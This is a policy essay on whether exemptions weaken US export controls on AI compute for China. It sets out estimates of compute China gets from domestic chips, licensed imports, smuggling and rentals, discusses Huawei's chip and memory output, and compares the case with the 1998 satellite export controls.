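Whether leaving out a strong control weakens the whole regime depends on what is being controlled. Computing power is additive, so if a country gets 30 percent of its compute through an open channel, closing that channel would reduce its compute by at most 30 percent, and controls on the other 70 percent still have an effect. Model weights can be copied, so a single copy beyond the reach of the controls can defeat them for that model.

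### Adding chips and copying weights

In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, former White House official Chris McGuire says a country's computing power is the quality of its chips times their quantity, so a developer can make up for weaker chips by combining more of them. He limits this to reasonably modern AI chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* similarly warns against counting laptop processors and AI chips together, and presents concentrations of the best chips as a greater concern than many weak ones.

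For weights, suppose a developer keeps a model in 20 data centers, and thieves have a 2 percent chance of stealing it from each one in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33 percent

If the government exempts one data center from its security rules and the risk of theft there rises to 50 percent, the overall chance of a theft doubles to about 66 percent, even though the exemption covers only a twentieth of the copies. Exempting a twentieth of a country's chip supply would not have a comparable effect.

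If a model is stolen or published, the damage is confined to that model, and the developer can guard the next one better. Whoever holds a copy needs chips to run it for many users, so chip controls limit how widely an army or a company can use it. They do little to stop one person who wants the model's help with a weapon, because a single server may be enough.

A finished AI chip needs both a processor and memory, so a company's chip output is limited by whichever it has less of. Exempting one of these parts from controls can raise output at once, but only if it is the scarcer one.

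### A model with four channels

A country can get compute from its own chipmakers, from licensed imports, from smugglers and from foreign data centers that rent out chips:

total compute = domestic + licensed + smuggled + rented

Closing a channel removes its share, minus whatever its users can replace elsewhere:

loss = size of the channel × (1 − share of users' demand that moves)

A hypothetical country has compute equal to a million H100s. It makes the equivalent of 300,000 itself, imports 200,000 under license, smuggles in 100,000 and rents 400,000. If other governments end the rentals and the renters replace a quarter of what they lose, the country has a net loss of 300,000, or 30 percent of its compute.

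Suppose the governments stop licensed sales instead and leave rentals open. If the importers can replace half of their chips by renting, the country loses only 100,000 H100-equivalents. If rentals were already closed, the importers might replace just a tenth of their chips through smugglers, and the country would lose 180,000. The open rental market therefore reduces the import control's effect by 80,000. The "weakest link" argument holds for compute to that extent, but the import control still removes 100,000 H100-equivalents while rentals are open.

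The Institute for Security and Technology expects Chinese companies to switch between buying and renting chips as access changes. If they could easily buy H200s, they would rent less, because owning chips is often cheaper and less exposed to policy changes. If Washington restricted rentals, some renters would try to buy weaker chips, and others might turn to smugglers.

After Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, Chinese companies moved training to Southeast Asia and smuggled chips into China. The Financial Times reported more than $1 billion in smuggled chips over the next three months, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Legal H20 sales had supplied roughly that much each quarter. This suggests that buyers replaced a good part of what they lost, but not necessarily all of it, because some of the smuggling would have happened anyway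 and an H20 is better at running models than its arithmetic speed suggests.

### Where China's compute comes from

Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk added up China's compute from every channel in early 2026. He converted chips to H100-equivalents by comparing their peak 8-bit speeds. He used Epoch AI's sales estimates for legal imports and mostly reported shipments for Chinese chips. He estimated smuggling and rentals with simulations that drew each uncertain quantity at random 200,000 times.

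| Channel | Median (H100-equivalents) | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32% |
| Rented chips | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

About 400,000 of the legal imports were chips that Nvidia and AMD sold within the American limits, mainly the H800 and the H20. If Zakaria's medians are right, half of China's computing power came from these chips and the rentals, neither of which American rules prohibited.

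That does not mean stricter rules would have halved it. One way to judge the effect is to turn a loss into a delay:

delay = doubling time × log₂(1 ÷ share that remains)

If China's compute doubles every year, losing all the rented chips would leave it with 64 percent of its total and set it back about eight months. If renters replaced half of what they lost, the delay would be a little over three months. Such a delay might matter a great deal to a government that wants to stay ahead during a critical period, but it would not prevent China from eventually reaching any given level of computing power.

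For a second ChinaTalk estimate, Nick Corvino instead worked out how much compute China would need to train and run its models, and also arrived at 2.8 million. No numbers were shared between the two estimates beforehand, but Corvino admits that his involved more guesswork and that their errors may happen to cancel out.

Rentals are the most uncertain part. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure starts from the roughly 20 million sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies with no cloud business leaves 16 million, subtracting the chips that American frontier labs use leaves 11 million, and further deductions leave about 9 million available for rent. Chinese companies could not plausibly be renting all of these, and the author thinks the true figure is near the bottom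 of the range.

Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips overseas for large training runs, because signals take too long to travel. This is probably wrong for a run inside one data center, where the chips exchange results with each other and only the training data and the finished weights have to cross the sea. Alibaba and ByteDance also seem to have trained their best models on rented chips. Chinese rules on sending data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle than distance.

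Estimates of China's share of the world's compute depend on which channels they include. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, but this figure leaves out smuggled chips and most of China's smaller chip designers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes a later count, based on customs and production data, that puts about 10 percent of the compute since 2022 in China and 72 percent in the United States. Zakaria's total, which includes rentals, is about 14 percent of the world's compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives China 15 percent and the United States 75 percent, but it covers only the large clusters its researchers could identify.

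China looks stronger when measured by its number of chips than by its computing power. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that at the end of 2025 China would have 4.6 million AI chips and the United States 14.3 million, about three times as many. The roughly 4.4 million chips in Zakaria's legal and domestic categories have less combined computing power than 1.4 million H100s.

### How much is smuggled

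Smuggling limits what closing exemptions or any other channel can achieve. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The median estimate is that smuggled chips made up a tenth of the training compute China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 percent.

Epoch's estimate is higher, at 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its researchers started with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing or ended up in China, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They discounted doubtful allegations and scaled up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. Separately, they multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese gray market by the volume each might handle, and got 700,000.

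The detection rate is the weak point. Epoch chose its median of 25 percent partly by comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and the rate could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. Two cases, the alleged diversion of servers made by Supermicro and the chips missing from Megaspeed's data centers, account for nearly 90 percent of the listed computing power. No court has ruled on most of the allegations, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

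Trade records offer a rough check on the scale of smuggling Epoch describes. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large is consistent with smuggling on that scale.

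### Huawei's output

Chinese chipmakers are the channel that Washington can influence least directly, and Huawei is the largest of them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 output would have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million chips equal about 23 million. Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6 percent at the extreme of Epoch's range.

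The share is also small in other estimates. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites the Institute for Progress, which expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, about 1 to 2 percent of the 6.89 million it expects for the United States. A B300 has roughly two and a half times the 8-bit speed of an H100, so even the upper figure equals only about 400,000 H100s, less than half of what Epoch expects from Huawei.

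The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* deliberately made the generous assumption that Huawei would produce 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, the computing power Huawei produces would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia's output is growing faster. The assumption for 2025 was double the highest public estimate at the time, yet it matches Epoch's later figure. Analysts had underestimated how many chips Huawei could make, but their conclusion about its computing power relative to Nvidia's has held up.

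Much of this output was not made entirely in China. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes how a Chinese proxy company got TSMC to make about 3 million processor dies for Huawei, in violation of export controls. Those dies could provide as much computing power as a million H100s. By Zakaria's count, Huawei's chips to date have needed about 1.9 million dies, since the larger model uses two, so TSMC's dies alone could have supplied them all. This one enforcement failure probably added more to China's compute than all the smuggling in Epoch's median estimate.

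Memory is now Huawei's scarcest part. Epoch expects half of Huawei's 2026 chips to use slower memory to avoid the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). About 430,000 more would use HBM that Huawei stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or smuggled in during 2025. Only about 240,000 would use Chinese-made HBM, and another 80,000 would use smuggled HBM. The United States restricted AI chips two years before it restricted the memory inside them, and Huawei is still using memory it bought in between.

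If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. An exemption for HBM would therefore do far more harm than one of equal value for a part Huawei already has plenty of. But as Chinese memory production grows, Epoch expects the main limit to start shifting by 2028 from memory to the speed of Huawei's processors. Controls on lithography machines would then matter more, because they hold that speed down.

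### Do the controls hold China back?

Chinese developers say they lack chips. Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* quotes DeepSeek as saying that money had never been its problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". A journalist who visited several leading Chinese labs in 2026 came to the same view in Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, which mentions an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry.

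Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* discusses a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips. If the transcript is genuine, one of China's best labs was getting a modest cluster from the country's largest chipmaker, though it was still several times more powerful than the cluster that trained DeepSeek's V3 model.

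Data centers also differ in scale. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. That is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee. Epoch expects the Huawei site to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, a small fraction of what Colossus 2 has now.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average, despite a large gap in compute. A rough calculation suggests how this is possible. If the compute used to train leading models doubles every six months, the best model of seven months ago took less than half as much as today's best. If better methods also halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, a developer could now match that older model with about a quarter of the compute of today's largest run. A Chinese lab with that much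 compute for its main training run could therefore stay seven months behind, even if China's total compute were far less than a quarter of America's.

The argument that compute adds up has a limit. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, at 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed, performs about 3 × 10^26 operations in three months, well above the reporting thresholds in American state laws. That cluster would take less than 4 percent of Zakaria's compute estimate for China. CSIS argues that the decisive question is whether China can concentrate enough compute, not how much it has in total. A channel that supplies a few percent of a country's compute may be enough to defeat a control meant to prevent a single powerful training run. The total matters more if the goal is to limit how many labs can compete, how many experiments they can run and how many customers they can serve.

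The best Chinese models are also weaker evidence against controls than people often suggest. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s that Nvidia could sell without a license, and Alibaba and ByteDance rented their chips legally. These cases show what the exemptions let through but give little evidence of how those companies would have done without the chips. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* takes the moderate view that controls can slow and disrupt Chinese efforts but cannot stop them, which fits this evidence.

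### What exemptions can achieve

Supporters of exemptions argue that a narrower regime can work better than a strict one, partly because buyers who can get American chips remain dependent on them. This approach has a poor record with China. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Beijing has reportedly approved some foreign chips only if the buyer also bought Chinese ones, so H200s may be a stopgap while Chinese production grows. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion, largely on existing orders, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Dependence lasts only while the buyer's government permits it, so the argument is better suited to countries such as Indonesia and Brazil, which have no equivalent of Huawei to protect.

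Another argument is that renting keeps Chinese companies where Americans can watch them, but there is little public sign so far that anyone is doing so. Zakaria asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would tell him. American intelligence agencies may know more, but policymakers outside them have had to debate rentals using estimates that differ by a factor of thirteen.

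The argument from limited staff is stronger. Tan cites Government Accountability Office reviews that found BIS already struggles to enforce its hardware rules. Every small order that needs a license takes staff time away from larger cases. In Epoch's list of alleged smuggling, the two biggest cases involve about eight times as much computing power as all the others combined. Journalists and prosecutors are more likely to find large schemes, so the real gap is probably smaller. Even so, BIS would gain more from catching another scheme like the Supermicro one than from reviewing a thousand orders for ten chips each.

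Exempting small users creates a problem, however, if a large user can pretend to be many small ones. Members of a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology noted that if a developer could split a sensitive job among ten clusters, the threshold might have to be ten times lower to catch it. Cloud companies would then have to compare records across many accounts, most belonging to people who have done nothing wrong, so the exemption would no longer save much work.

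Supporters argue that exemptions keep allies and companies inside the regime. They usually cite satellites as an example of how overly strict rules lead foreign customers to look for suppliers who do not use American parts, so that the United States loses both the sales and its control.

### The satellite controls of 1998

In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a communications satellite built by the American company Loral crashed seconds after launch. American engineers helped review the failure, and a congressional committee later concluded that their help with this and earlier accidents had given China knowledge useful for missiles. Commercial satellites had recently moved from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's looser controls. In October 1998 Congress ordered them back, and from March 1999 satellites and their parts, even ordinary ones, counted as munitions.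 The change was aimed at China, but companies also needed the State Department's permission for sales to most allies.

The American industry's share of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue then fell from a little over 60 percent in the late 1990s to about 40 percent a decade later, according to trade association figures. The engineer Ryan Zelnio, writing in *The Space Review* in 2006, put the American share of commercial satellites at 83 percent before the change and 50 percent after it. The French company now called Thales Alenia Space advertised satellites free of controlled American parts, and from 2005 Chinese rockets launched several of them.

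It is much less clear that the controls caused most of the loss. The telecommunications bust of 2000 sharply reduced orders for commercial satellites. The late 1990s are also an unusually high baseline, because American companies were then building dozens of satellites for the Iridium and Globalstar telephone networks, both of which later went bankrupt. European governments supported their own manufacturers, which merged into stronger competitors.

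In a survey published in 2007 by the Air Force and the Commerce Department, American space companies attributed about $600 million a year in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 to export controls. World revenue from satellite manufacturing was roughly $10 billion a year, so a drop of 20 percentage points in market share would be worth about $2 billion. By the companies' estimate, the controls therefore explain less than a third of the decline, even though the survey also covered companies that made other space equipment. The companies had a reason to exaggerate their losses, but they might also have been unaware of customers who never asked them for a bid.

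In 2013, Congress allowed the president to relax the rules on satellite exports, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list in late 2014, though exports to China remained banned. This history supports exemptions for allies, because the strict rules had burdened sales that posed little danger and given European companies a selling point. It offers much less support for exempting sales to China.

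The comparison with AI chips is also imperfect because the threat that foreign buyers will leave is weaker for chips in 2026 than it was for satellites in 1999. Satellite customers who wanted to avoid American rules could buy from experienced European manufacturers, whereas customers who want to avoid Nvidia can turn to Huawei, which makes less than 4 percent as much computing power and cannot meet demand at home. The threat is most serious for chipmaking equipment, where the allies have leading companies of their own.

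### When an exemption does serious damage

For compute, an exemption is tolerable if it can supply only a small part of a rival's total and other buyers cannot start using it. Limiting each customer is not enough, because the number of customers can grow. The January 2026 policy on H200s limited total shipments, but so loosely that BIS approved about 880,000 chips in six months. If all of those chips reached Chinese data centers, they would add around 30 percent to Zakaria's estimate of China's compute. By contrast, the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders would have done little harm if BIS could have stopped one buyer from ordering under many names.

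The potential size of an exempted channel also matters. When BIS decided in 2022 not to restrict cloud rentals, few Chinese companies needed them. Rentals grew once other sources of compute closed, and by 2026 they may have been China's largest source. An exemption that looks small when officials write it therefore needs a cap, or at least reports that would show whether its use is growing.

Some exemptions are easier to reverse than others. A government can end chip rentals, and the chips it has already allowed to be exported will become outdated if it refuses to license the next generation. A lithography machine can produce chips for many years, so an exemption for one has a longer effect unless the supplier also controls the parts and servicing. Model weights can't be recalled once they are published, so a decision to restrict them is only useful before publication.

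An exemption for a factory's scarcest input deserves the most caution, even if the sales look small. In 2026, that input is high-bandwidth memory for Huawei. The scarcest input changes, so BIS would have to keep reviewing which exemptions are safe. BIS has not published an estimate of how much compute China gets from each channel, and without one, neither Congress nor the public can judge whether an exemption is small.
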